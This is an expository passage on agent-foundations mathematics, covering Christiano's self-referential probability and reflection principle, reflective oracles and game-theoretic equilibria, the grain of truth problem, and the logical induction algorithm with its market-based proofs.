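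P is a function that mathematicians describe from outside the formal language, while Pr is a symbol that can occur in the language's sentences. Ideally, Pr(⌜φ⌝) would express P(φ) exactly, so that P gave probability 1 to every true statement about its own values. This is impossible because the diagonal lemma provides a sentence G equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) is below 1, then P must give probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P must give probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1", which contradicts G, so P(G) = 0.

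The paper's reflection principle is slightly weaker. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

P therefore assigns probability 1 to statements that give its own values to any desired accuracy, but it need not assign probability 1 to a statement of any exact value. One author compared this to programming, where he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

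Yudkowsky illustrated the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." This sentence, W, is equivalent to Pr(⌜W⌝) < 0.3.

1. Suppose P(W) is below 0.3. By the reflection principle, "Pr(⌜W⌝) < 0.3" has probability 1. This is equivalent to W, so P(W) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(W) is above 0.3. Then "Pr(⌜W⌝) > 0.3" has probability 1, so W is certainly false and P(W) = 0, another contradiction.
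3. P(W) is therefore exactly 0.3.

This last case is not a contradiction. The principle requires P to be certain that Pr(⌜W⌝) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and in every narrower interval around 0.3, but it doesn't require certainty about which side of 0.3 the value is on. P can assign 30% probability to the value being slightly below 0.3 and 70% to it being slightly above. W then has probability 30%, as required.

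These tiny differences are smaller than any ordinary fraction. A LessWrong reader showed this with a sentence Z equivalent to Pr(⌜Z⌝) = 0. If P(Z) were above 1/n for some n, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜Z⌝) > 1/n and so probability 0 to Z, which is a contradiction. P(Z) is therefore 0, and P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜Z⌝) ≠ 0. By the reflection principle, P also assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜Z⌝) < 1/n for every ordinary n. The value of Pr(⌜Z⌝) must be infinitesimal, like the reciprocals of the infinite "numbers" that PA's axioms allow.

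As Christiano acknowledged, P gives probability 1 to each instance of the reflection principle but probability 0 to the general statement that Pr obeys it. This follows from the case of G. Under the weaker principle, P(G) is 1, so P also gives probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 1, by an infinitesimal amount. If Pr obeyed the reflection principle in general, it would have to give "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1" probability exactly 1. It would then have to give G probability exactly 1 too, which contradicts G. A reasoner that used P would therefore obey the principle while being certain that it did not. PA has a milder limitation, since it only fails to prove its own soundness schema.

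Philosophers have found similar limits. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that a very modest set of axioms contradicts the principle that anyone certain of a statement is also certain of being certain of it. The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, the principle would make it certain that λ has probability 1, and so certain that λ is false. λ therefore does not have probability 1. This conclusion is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ. Everything the theory proves has probability 1, so λ does have probability 1, which is a contradiction. Christiano's version avoids this because certainty about φ implies only that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is certainly above 0.999, 0.9999 and so on.

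Catrin Campbell-Moore chose a different solution in *How to express self-referential probability*. She adapted a construction by Saul Kripke, in which some sentences never receive a truth value, to a set of possible worlds with probabilities attached. Some statements about a sentence's probability then remain undetermined. Christiano and his co-authors wanted to avoid this kind of gap, but accepting it lets her framework do without infinitesimal errors.

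### Why such probabilities exist

The argument about W shows only that one sentence causes no contradiction. The paper uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to show that some P satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences at once. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a LessWrong post, explains the construction.

Each coherent P is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence. The set of coherent assignments is convex, because averaging two of them gives another. It is also compact, the property that replaces "closed and bounded" in infinitely many dimensions. For each P in this set, let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the statement a < Pr(φ) < b whenever a < P(φ) < b is true. If P belongs to f(P), it gives probability 1 to all the true statements of this form about itself, so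 it satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's theorem provides such an assignment if f meets three conditions:

- f(P) is never empty. Take any structure in which T holds and let Pr stand for P there. All the required statements are true in it, so the assignment that gives 1 to whatever is true in that structure belongs to f(P).
- f(P) is convex. If two assignments both give a statement probability 1, so does any average of them.
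- The graph of f is closed. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches P. If a < P(φ) < b, then the same holds for all assignments far enough along the sequence. Members of their images therefore give "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" probability 1, and so does the limit of those members.

The last step needs the strict inequalities. If the principle used "at most" in place of "less than", P(φ) could equal b exactly while every assignment in the sequence gave φ a slightly higher probability. The graph would then be missing a limit point, and the sentence G shows that a fixed point may not exist in that case.

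The theorem does not select a particular P. For a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has a probability above 1/2", the reflection principle allows only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, and gives no reason to prefer one of them. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question for provability by showing that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 post that grew out of a workshop in Seattle, describes an attempt to find a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem for such sentences.

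### A result that arrived a day late

Yudkowsky described the workshop in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a March 2013 LessWrong post. Christiano arrived with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem. The four participants then spent the week proving that one version after another either could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that looked workable. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at impossibility results without the AI problem to motivate them.

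Yudkowsky called the theorem "a possible fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem but stressed that the work was preliminary. He also mentioned hopes for a probabilistic set theory in which every property defines a set. In ordinary set theory, that assumption leads to Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. In the probabilistic version, the statement that this set contains itself could have probability 1/2. He warned that the set theory work could easily fail.

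The draft brought MIRI attention from mathematicians it had not reached before. Besides Gowers, the mathematical physicist John Baez discussed it on Google+ and then in a longer blog post. One LessWrong reader had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy. Another's confidence that MIRI would succeed in its mission was still fairly low, but much higher than a few days earlier. A third found the mathematics interesting but could not see how it related to AI safety.

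One reader also pointed out that the main theorem was trivial as stated, because it applied the reflection principle only to sentences of the original language, which do not contain Pr. An assignment of only zeros and ones would satisfy it. The proof did establish the stronger result, and the statement was just missing a prime mark. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records that Christiano presented the work at Harvard that October. Aaronson (2013), in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago*, pointed his blog's readers to talks by Christiano and Yudkowsky the same month.

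### What the theorem could not do

No program can compute P. Since P is coherent, it gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. No computable function can do this, or even put all the theorems above 1/2 and all the refuted sentences below it.

At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, found a limit on computable probabilities that improve over time. Their result is about two kinds of arithmetical statement. A Π₁ statement asserts that every number n has some property that a computer can check, for example that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A Π₂ statement asserts that for every n there is an m for which some checkable relation holds. An example is Goodstein's theorem, which states that for every starting number there is a step at which the Goodstein sequence reaches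 zero.

It seems that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true Π₁ statement should approach certainty that it is true. According to MIRI, which released their report in December 2014, Sawin and Demski proved that any computable method that does this and meets some plausible coherence conditions will eventually give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π₂ statements.

This happens because no computable sequence of guesses can eventually separate all true Π₂ statements from false ones. If a Π₂ statement is false, there is some n for which no m works. "No m works for this n" is a true Π₁ statement, so its probability approaches 1, and the probability of the false Π₂ statement approaches 0. If the probabilities of all true Π₂ statements stayed above some fixed positive level, the method would eventually separate the true ones from the false ones, which is impossible. This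 does not contradict Christiano's theorem, which is not about computable probabilities, but a computable substitute has to give up some property that looks reasonable.

Some difficulties remain even when the probabilities need not be computable. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir had studied probabilities over a language that combines arithmetic with statements about observations. Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function on the whole language, so they required a definition only for simple observational sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) objects that this restriction excludes beliefs about arithmetic, even though the richer language was meant to express more complex beliefs. The paper looks for alternatives. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a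 computable alternative, the logical inductor, whose probabilities for sentences like W approach the threshold over time.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a problem that would remain even if an agent could use P. Let G be equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Action B pays $5. A is worth $9 on average, so the agent should take it. But if the agent calculates the value of each action by assuming that it takes that action, there appears to be a P that satisfies every requirement and still leads it to take B.

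Under this P, the agent takes B with probability 1 and A with probability 0. Inside the language, the probability that it takes A can still be a positive infinitesimal. The probability of G given A is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle does not constrain. If this ratio is above 1/2, A looks worse than B, so the agent takes B, which is consistent with P.

Another commenter had run into similar problems and doubted that a stronger principle would help. To evaluate action A, the agent needs a coherent picture of a world in which it takes A. If the reflection principle also had to hold in that world, the agent would see that A was not its best choice and would not take it.

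P did not solve the problem of trusting successors either. When Yudkowsky announced the theorem, he wrote that nobody had yet worked out whether or how it would help with the Löbian obstacle, and that an answer would need a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent. Fallenstein later showed that the logic leads to the procrastination paradox, in which nobody ever presses the button.

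### Reflective oracles

The commenter who doubted stronger principles also suggested a more modest use for P. An agent could evaluate an action by inserting it into a description of the decision problem, without asking how likely it was to take that action. The commenter believed that players who did this with the same P would play a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved a similar theorem about programs instead of sentences in *Reflective Oracles* (2015).

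Work on reflective oracles began with a difficulty in game theory. Two programs that play matching pennies cannot both predict each other's definite choices, even if each knows the other's code and has unlimited computing power. Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players randomize, but they also have to list the players separately from the rest of the world, even though real players are ordinary physical objects.

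In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult to get answers it could not compute. A halting oracle, for example, reveals whether any ordinary program eventually stops. It is no help here, because it cannot in general predict programs that use the halting oracle themselves. A reflective oracle O answers questions about programs that may consult O. Given a program M and a rational number p, it returns 1 or 0 according to these rules:

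- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any probability of returning 1.

The rules can be extended to programs that may run forever. O then counts the probability that the program never halts toward one output or the other.

A program M can be written to contradict the oracle O. It queries O on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs the opposite of the answer, 1 − O(M, 0.3). O cannot always return 1, because M would then never output 1 and the correct answer would be 0. Nor can O always return 0, because M would then always output 1. The only solution is for O to return 1 with probability 0.7. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, the one case where O may randomize. This matches W, where the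 chance of being slightly above 0.3 was also 70%.

Fallenstein and colleagues again used Kakutani's theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. They applied it to the allowed revisions of an infinite table of guessed probabilities. For each program M, the entry eval(M) is a guess at the probability that M outputs 1. For each question (M, p), the entry query(M, p) is a guess at the probability that the oracle returns 1.

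1. The new query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
2. If M stops at once with output 1 or 0, the new eval(M) is 1 or 0.
3. If M takes an ordinary step and becomes program N, the new eval(M) is the old eval(N).
4. If M flips a coin or consults the oracle, the new eval(M) is the average over what M may become, weighted by the coin's probabilities or by the relevant query entry.

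When eval(M) equals p, the first rule allows any value from 0 to 1, which replaces a jump with a vertical line. Each table's allowed revisions therefore form a convex set, and the map from tables to revisions has a closed graph, so some table is among its own revisions. That table's query entries define a reflective oracle.

### Why the players reach an equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating the world. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent gives these amounts utilities of 1 and 0.75. It writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

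(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

In an uncertain world, E samples the two utilities by running a model of the world with each action inserted. The agent asks the oracle, without running E, whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. Here the probability is 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20. In general the oracle returns the number of the better action, and it may randomize only when both are equally good.

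The model of the world may contain other agents that choose in the same way. Each agent's program E then refers to the other agents, whose programs refer back to it, but the oracle can still answer every question. Each agent takes an action with positive probability only if no other action is better given what the others do, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the oracle must answer each agent's question with a fair coin toss, so the randomness in the agents' strategies comes from the oracle.

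Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players play it. For suitable finite sets of questions, one can also build a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers, so any method for finding Nash equilibria will find part of a reflective oracle.

All players consult the same oracle, which determines the equilibrium, so they never have to work out which one the others expect. The theory does not explain how real agents would agree on an equilibrium. Access to each other's code does not make these agents cooperate either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so they always defect. Two FairBots cooperate because each makes its action depend on a proof about the other's action, while an agent that uses the oracle treats the other player's action as fixed.

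The agents also inherit the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a forum post, describes an infinite line of agents, each of which must press a button unless the oracle gives probability 1 to some later agent pressing it. Suppose the probability that a given agent or any later one presses the button were below 1. The probability that a later agent presses it would then also be below 1, so the given agent would have to press it, making the first probability 1. The oracle must therefore give probability 1 at every point in the line. But this does not restrict what any particular agent does, so perhaps none of them ever presses the button.

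In the discussion, one reader found the paradox hard to take seriously because it needs infinitely many agents. In a finite line, the last agent has nobody to rely on. The reply was that even in the infinite case, people immediately see that someone has to press the button, so a theory that doesn't account for this doesn't describe how they reason. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which actions in the distant future make little difference. That would rule out the paradox, but it would also rule out the goals of anyone who thinks it much better for civilization to last forever than to end after some very long time.

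### Players who must learn about each other

The agents in the 2015 paper already know the game and one another's programs. Learning agents have to start from a set of hypotheses, and a suitable set is hard to find when there is more than one learner. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, updates the weights as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so the environments it considers do not include a world that contains a second AIXI, and two AIXIs that meet cannot represent each other correctly.

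Suppose players repeat a game forever, and each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. They proved in 1993 that if every player also acts optimally on its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium to within any chosen margin ε, meaning that no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the optimal responses to beliefs about that set.

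*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player believes that the opponent's strategy comes from a certain set. For each time t, the set contains the strategy of cooperating until t or until the opponent defects, and defecting from then on. It also contains the same strategy without the time limit. A player with these beliefs will cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is itself a strategy in the set. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response to some beliefs lies outside the set. Economists had proved several theorems showing that various attractive properties cannot all hold in such a set.

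Leike and colleagues used the set of all environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate.

1. Some programs may run forever without producing an output, so their probabilities add up to less than 1. The oracle fills the gap. For each program, one searches for the value of p at which the oracle's answers change from 1 to 0, and uses it as the probability of output 1.
2. A Bayesian player predicts by taking a weighted average over all these programs. A program with the oracle can compute that average, so the player's own predictions belong to the set. This step fails for AIXI, whose average over computable environments is not computable.
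3. A program with the oracle can also compute the expected future reward of each action. The player then picks the better one with the same kind of question as before, asking whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2.

An optimal player is therefore also a program in the set. Each player can assign positive probability to a world that contains other players as powerful as itself.

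### Computable only in the limit

Fallenstein and colleagues had shown that a reflective oracle exists, but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses for each answer that converge to the right value. Their program works with partial oracles, which cover only the first k questions and round each probability to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.

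1. For each k there are finitely many partial oracles. The program can check one by running the programs in the first k questions for k steps each and looking for violations of the oracle's rules.
2. It starts with a partial oracle for one question, extends it to two, then three, and so on, keeping only extensions that pass the check.
3. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another.

A full reflective oracle exists, so some path can be extended indefinitely. Each level has finitely many options, so the program can revise its choice there only finitely many times. Its guesses therefore converge to a reflective oracle.

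One can stop the program at any time and read off its current guess, but that guess may be far from the final answer, and one cannot tell how far or whether the program has finished revising it. With an ordinary computable number, one can ask for a certain accuracy and know when the program has reached it. No reflective oracle is computable in that stronger sense. Leike and colleagues' claim that their results can be approximated "arbitrarily closely" is correct, but it does not provide a usable algorithm.

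Reflective oracles are nevertheless weaker than halting oracles. If some program could solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, it could do so with the limit-computable one. Being able to solve the halting problem makes it possible to find out when a converging sequence of guesses has come close enough to its limit, so a program could calculate the reflective oracle's answer to a question about itself without asking the oracle that question. The program could then do the opposite with certainty, leaving the oracle no chance to randomize. That is impossible, so no program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

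### When the game is unknown

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that the players know which game they are playing. If they have to learn that too, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues considered two players who play matching pennies repeatedly without knowing that this is the game. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, plays heads, heads, tails over and over. Player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the time and could win every time by always playing heads. Player 2 could also easily do better.

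Both players may still be acting optimally on their beliefs. Each can start out almost certain that departing from its pattern would lead to zero reward forever. Neither ever tests this belief, because its present reward is better than nothing. The players therefore never reach an equilibrium, even though both assigned positive probability to the true situation from the start.

The solution was Thompson sampling. From time to time, a player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. The randomness makes the player explore enough to correct its initial bias. In any computable game, if all players do this, then for any margin ε, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1. But the players learn to respond well only in situations that arise, so their plans for other situations may remain poor. Leike's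 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs.

The title of the 2016 paper somewhat overstated its result. In 2024, Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Hutter and Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, they write that the earlier paper did not "fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had asked about Bayesian players in a known game.

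Wyeth and his co-authors supplied the missing proof that Bayesian players approach an equilibrium when they repeat a known game, provided their beliefs cover all strategies computable with the oracle. These equilibria involve randomizing, although Bayesian reasoning doesn't require the players to randomize.

The 2015 and 2016 papers defined the oracle for programs with two possible outputs. With more outputs, separate yes-or-no answers could imply probabilities that don't add up to 1, so the new definition requires all the answers about a given program to agree with a single set of probabilities that adds up to 1. Wyeth and colleagues proved that a limit-computable oracle of this kind exists.

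They also used the oracle for an agent that predicts itself. AIXI plans by considering every sequence of actions it might take. An agent could instead predict its own future actions, as it predicts everything else, and choose its next action on that basis. Its behavior would then depend on predictions that have to be right about that behavior. A reflective oracle allows the agent's beliefs about its own strategy to be consistent with the strategy it follows.

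## 2016: logical induction

In September 2016, five MIRI researchers published *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues), which gave an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language like PA's and revises the probabilities day by day. The sentences include statements about the algorithm's own probabilities. A computer could in principle run this algorithm, whereas no program can compute Christiano's probabilities, and a program that approximates a reflective oracle cannot determine how far off its current approximation is.

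### Uncertainty about what one could work out

Yuan (2016) began *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post for mathematicians, by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10, although the digit is not random. Similarly, someone guessing whether a particular number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime can start from the fact that about one in 230 numbers of that size is prime. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty, about statements that are settled by what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Uncertainty about a coin toss is different because no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed.

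Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", because a provable statement follows from anything. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit. I. J. Good, who later proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, had recognized this problem by 1950.

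The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this standard is too strict for anyone with limited time to think. For example, a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of some number can take money from anyone who bets on that digit without calculating it. Ian Hacking, and later Eells, wanted a weaker standard that a limited reasoner could meet.

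People in and around MIRI had already tried several approaches. In 2012 Demski described a computable procedure whose probabilities become consistent in the limit. But such a procedure may assign inconsistent probabilities along the way. If a slow program must output either 0 or 1, the procedure could give both outputs a probability of 100% until the program finished. Earlier in 2016, Garrabrant and others proposed a condition called inductive coherence, which deals with some of these cases. For example, it requires that if exactly one of three statements must be true, their probabilities approach a total of 1 even before anyone knows which one is true.

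*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit with bets, which are two of the 17, and then proved that ten others follow.

### A market in sentences

The algorithm's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. A separate deductive process releases a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

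A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The program must produce its strategy for day n in polynomial time, for example in at most n³ steps. The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader has to shift from buying to selling gradually over a range of prices, though the range can be very narrow.

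Traders can profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. One trader in the paper compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, which always has the same truth value. If the prices are 40 and 60 cents, it buys a fifth of a share of the cheaper one and sells the same amount of the other. The two holdings cancel out, and the trader keeps 4 cents.

Some sentences never appear on the list of theorems, and neither do their negations, so the definition needs a way to value shares in them. Garrabrant and colleagues define a world as any labeling of sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems released so far true. A trader's holdings have a definite value in each world. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, never falls below some fixed level but has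 no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader running in polynomial time exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then. After that, it gains 50 cents a day with no further risk, so it exploits the market.

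A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market in provability, which pays out only when someone proves a sentence. In that market, φ and its negation could both be worthless. Valuing shares by worlds makes the prices of φ and its negation add up to $1 in the limit.

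### Setting prices that no trader can beat

The prices and the traders' behavior depend on each other. The algorithm first solves this problem for a single trader with a known strategy for the day. It uses an adjustment that takes any list of prices for the sentences in that strategy and adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. Results above 1 become 1, and results below 0 become 0. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the adjustment is continuous because the trades vary continuously with the prices. By Brouwer's theorem, it therefore leaves some list of prices unchanged.

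The trader cannot profit at those prices. If it buys shares of a sentence, the price must be $1, because otherwise the adjustment would raise it, and a share can never be worth more than $1. If it sells shares, the price must be zero, so it receives nothing. Otherwise it does not trade. For example, suppose a trader buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, and sells if that number is negative. The adjustment turns every price into p + 0.6 − p = 0.6, so the market sets the price at 60 cents, and the trader does not trade.

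Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find these prices, and they may be irrational. But since the trades are continuous, fractions close to the exact prices work almost as well. The algorithm searches the finite lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. It can check this because only the truth values of the traded sentences matter, which leaves finitely many cases. The trader's total gain is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

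The algorithm next combines all efficient traders into one.

1. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops a program that runs for longer than its polynomial allows. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Whenever a copy's trades could cost more than it has left in some possible world, the algorithm scales them down.
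3. A "trading firm" adds up the trades of all these copies, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. On day n it uses only the first n traders, so the calculation is finite.

With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2. Suppose trader 3 could exploit the market without ever losing as much as $2. Its copy with a $2 budget would make the same trades, and the firm would hold 1/32 of them. Even 1/32 of an unlimited gain is unlimited, and the firm's other trades could lose at most $2, so the firm would exploit the market too.

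Each day, the algorithm computes the firm's strategy and sets prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. The firm's total gain stays below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

### A sentence about its own price

The algorithm is a program, so PA can describe its prices, and the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a buyer profits; at a price of 30 cents, for example, the buyer gains 70 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and a seller gains the full price. A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price would therefore always profit.

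Continuity rules out this trader. A permitted strategy might buy one share at 49 cents or less and sell one at 51 cents or more, with the amount traded changing evenly in between. At 50 cents it neither buys nor sells, so the market sets the price there. Selling at 50 cents would make a profit, because χ is false at that price, but a trader that did so would also have to sell at very slightly lower prices, where χ is true and each share sold loses about 50 cents.

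A separate sentence of this kind can be written for each day. If the day's sentence costs less than 49 cents on infinitely many days, a trader can buy a share on one of those days, wait until the deductive process confirms the price, collect $1, and repeat. The trader never risks more than 49 cents and gains at least 51 cents each time, so it exploits the market. If the price is above 51 cents on infinitely many days, a trader can do the same by selling. A gradual version of either strategy satisfies the continuity rule. The same argument works for any smaller margin, so the prices must approach 50 cents.

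If the sentence instead reads "my price today is below 80 cents", the prices approach 80 cents. To an efficient trader, each sentence then looks about 80% likely to be true, so the price seems to have an 80% chance of being slightly below 80 cents and a 20% chance of being slightly above. Christiano's probabilities behaved similarly for the sentence W, but with infinitesimal differences that no program could compute. In logical induction, the differences are ordinary numbers that shrink over time, and anyone with enough computing power can check afterward whether the price was below 80 cents.

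### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0.

Sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes end up with prices strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell toward zero. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 50 cents, another when it was below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend less than $1 on an unlimited number of shares. Since PA never refutes the sentence, there is always a possible world in which each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

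Demski's procedure was also consistent in the limit. The new result concerned the prices of sentences before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. PA can still prove it for each input n by tracing the program's run, which may take an enormous number of steps. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any such sequence of theorems, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, no matter how much later its proof appears. If these prices kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share, waiting for the proof and buying again.

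"Logical Induction" compared this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan often stated results without proof, and after Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

The prices also reflect relationships between sentences. In the same example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of $1, even while nobody can tell which is true. In a shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues gave the general intuition that if the prices failed to reflect a pattern that some polynomial-time method could detect, a clever trader would use it to make money.

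These guarantees apply to infinite sequences and include no deadline. If every price were set to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profit from a single bad day. Nor can any program compute, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the price will be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. The price of a non-theorem has a limit below $1, so it would eventually be outside one of these margins after the computed day. Such a program could therefore be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do.

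### Calibration

Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient trader can find. The paper's example is the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could calculate the digits in time. If no efficient method can pick out a subset of these digits in which 7 is more or less common than one in ten, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Each price later moves to $0 or $1, when the deductive process reaches the answer. The theorem is proved, but applying it to π requires assuming that the digits have no such pattern.

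A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. A logical inductor has this property for a sequence of sentences that PA can settle, provided that the proportion of true sentences among those given a probability near 80% approaches a limit. The proportion may not do so. For example, sentences could come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where all the sentences in a group are true if a certain distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But the tenth group contains a billion sentences, far more than all the earlier groups together. If its digit is even, most of the sentences so far are true, and the inductor looks badly calibrated although it has made no avoidable mistake. Later groups can reverse the proportion repeatedly, so that it never approaches a limit.

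Even perfect calibration does not show much, because a forecaster who is sure that some statements are true can give them a probability of 80% to make up for others that turned out false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also proved that the market's bias, the average difference between price and truth, approaches zero if a polynomial-time program can find out how the earlier sentences in a sequence turned out before the market has to price the next one. The same is true of any part of the sequence that an efficient method can pick out in this way.

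### Trusting PA and trusting itself

PA cannot prove its own consistency, and a logical inductor over PA does not become certain of it either. Because PA neither proves nor refutes "PA is consistent", the probability the inductor assigns to that sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. The inductor therefore comes to assign high probability to the failure of any particular search for a contradiction, while still assigning some probability to a contradiction encoded by one of the infinite "numbers" that PA's axioms allow.

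A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until someone found a contradiction would achieve the same. Unlike that program, the market can also assign a low price to a theory's consistency before anyone finds a contradiction. If an efficient program lists a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "theory n is consistent" approaches zero, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found.

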